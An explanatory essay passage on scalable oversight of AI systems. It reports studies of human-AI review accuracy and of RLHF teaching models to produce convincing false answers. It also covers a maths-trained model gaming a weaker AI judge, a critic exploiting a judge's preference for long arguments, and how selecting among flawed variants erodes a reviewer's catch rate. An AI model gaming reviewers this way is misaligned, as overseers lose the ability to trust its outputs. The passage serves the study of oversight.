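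Jain and colleagues also varied the help people received with the doubtful sentences. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict improved their accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. With this help and majority votes, the combined system reached 91.3%.

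In a later round, raters from the same pool had become more accurate on their own, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than giving them no help. A company that tested its interface once and kept it for years could make its reviewers' judgment worse.

Routing did less well on two larger collections of tasks. Xu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy from 68.9% to just 69.3%, partly because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. Shi and colleagues found that people and AI made different mistakes, so a system that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78%, compared with 65% for the AI alone. But across 260 routing set-ups, even the best rule for each set-up scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below whichever of people or AI did better.

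### Choosing among screened answers and plans

An AI could also generate many plans, discard most of them and let a person choose from the rest. If it discards every safe plan, the best the person can do is reject all the plans that remain.

Shi and colleagues tested a simple version with answers instead of plans. Raters saw a model's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short explanation. On questions the model got wrong on its own, the raters' majority vote was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people without help. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions the model got right, so overall accuracy barely changed.

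On a test of detecting lies, when the model's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer the model had ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. The explanation for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or the questions may have misled people and models alike.

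The same researchers had people judge whether an AI agent's plans were safe. Without help, the majority vote was right on 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. Accuracy on these plans fell to 81.2% with the list of suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks, but rose on safe plans. These comparisons weren't randomised, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change.

### When training rewards approval

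A language model trained on human approval learns from its reviewers' verdicts, which the mammography software never did, so the evidence from ordinary triage is too optimistic in one respect. If people tend to approve confident, well-organised answers, training will make the model's answers more confident and better organised, including the wrong ones. Correcting the model with a reviewer's verdicts is useful only if those verdicts are mostly right.

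An early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), had people evaluate a model's reading-comprehension answers and computer programs from before and after RLHF, and measured how often they approved wrong ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* as showing that RLHF can encourage convincing but false answers.

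Kenton and colleagues saw a similar process with an AI judge. They trained a model on maths problems and rewarded it when a weaker model accepted its solution. The rewards kept rising during training, but the share of correct solutions began to fall. The researchers could see this only because they had an answer key, which the judge didn't use.

Selection can also make a good catch rate much less reassuring. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of flawed proposals, so that a single one has a 10% chance of getting past her. Now suppose an AI drafts 20 flawed variants, and a filter trained to predict her approval submits the most promising one. If her mistakes on the variants are independent, the chance that at least one of them would pass is:

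1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

If the filter can always pick out a variant the reviewer would miss, her catch rate on what she sees falls from 90% to 12%. To keep the chance of a miss at 5%, she would need to catch 99.7% of individual variants.

The real figure would be lower than 88%, because a filter would predict her approval imperfectly and because a reviewer who understands a flaw will probably reject most variants that contain it. The calculation applies even if the AI intends no deception, since training that keeps whatever people approve and discards the rest selects in the same way. A catch rate measured with ordinary planted errors would then overstate how well she catches errors that have survived the filter.

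A filter is also less useful if it shares the proposer's blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. It also warns that an AI judge may favour models that resemble it. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes. A filter with different blind spots might catch 80 and leave 20 for the reviewer to find, while one with similar blind spots might catch 40 and leave 60.

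In the data from Shi and colleagues, people's mistakes correlated less with a model's (0.41) than two models' mistakes did with each other (0.60). This is a good reason to keep people involved, if they can form their own view. But on questions the model got wrong, people were right less often once they had AI help. The help made their judgments more like the model's and so less useful as a check on it.

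### Rival AIs and planted flaws

Scalable oversight also has some advantages over ordinary triage. A second AI can challenge what the first one presents, whereas nobody argues for a job applicant that a filter has dropped. Kenton and colleagues repeated their maths training with a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%.

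The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but that may be too short to explain a complicated mistake. The judge was also an AI, so the result doesn't show that a human judge would stay reliable under the same pressure.

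A rival may not be enough to oversee a much stronger system. Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate did best for a given gap in ability. But in all four games, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

Scalable oversight is easier to test than oversight in most triage pipelines, because a researcher can easily put a mistake into an AI's work and see whether the reviewer finds it. A hospital can't give patients tumours to test its radiologists. *Tampered ML* (2026) takes machine-learning experiments from published papers, adds a realistic flaw to each design, and tests whether AI models notice. Human reviewers still had to confirm that the planted flaws were real and serious.

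The same approach could deal with part of the selection problem. Testers could write 20 flawed versions of a proposal, have a model predict which one the reviewer is most likely to approve, and plant that one. The catch rate would then measure how often the reviewer catches mistakes that were selected to win approval. It would still depend on how well the testers' model predicts approval, and the AI under oversight might predict it better.

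### Computer-checked proofs

Some work can be checked without a judge who could be persuaded. In a computer-checked proof, the author writes the theorem and the steps of its proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. However many variants an AI tries, a persuasive explanation won't make the program accept an invalid step.

The person therefore only has to check that the formal statement says what they meant, including its definitions and any assumptions the proof adds. They don't have to follow the proof. They can still make mistakes, because a formula can look familiar but mean something different. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing a number by zero also gives 0. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is true but useless. An AI trained only to get theorems accepted could learn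 to exploit such mistakes, but the reviewer has a short statement and some definitions to check instead of thousands of lines of argument.

Under the five conditions, the program covers every step, and its verdict doesn't depend on the AI that wrote them. The human sign-off covers the one question the program can't answer, and a mathematician who knows the subject is well placed to answer it.

Other mechanical checks are weaker. The answer key that Kenton and colleagues used checks only the final number, so a solution with faulty reasoning can pass. Software tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. Kenton and colleagues also list tasks for which no mechanical check exists, including summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between competing values. For these, a company still has to rely on a fallible human or AI judge.
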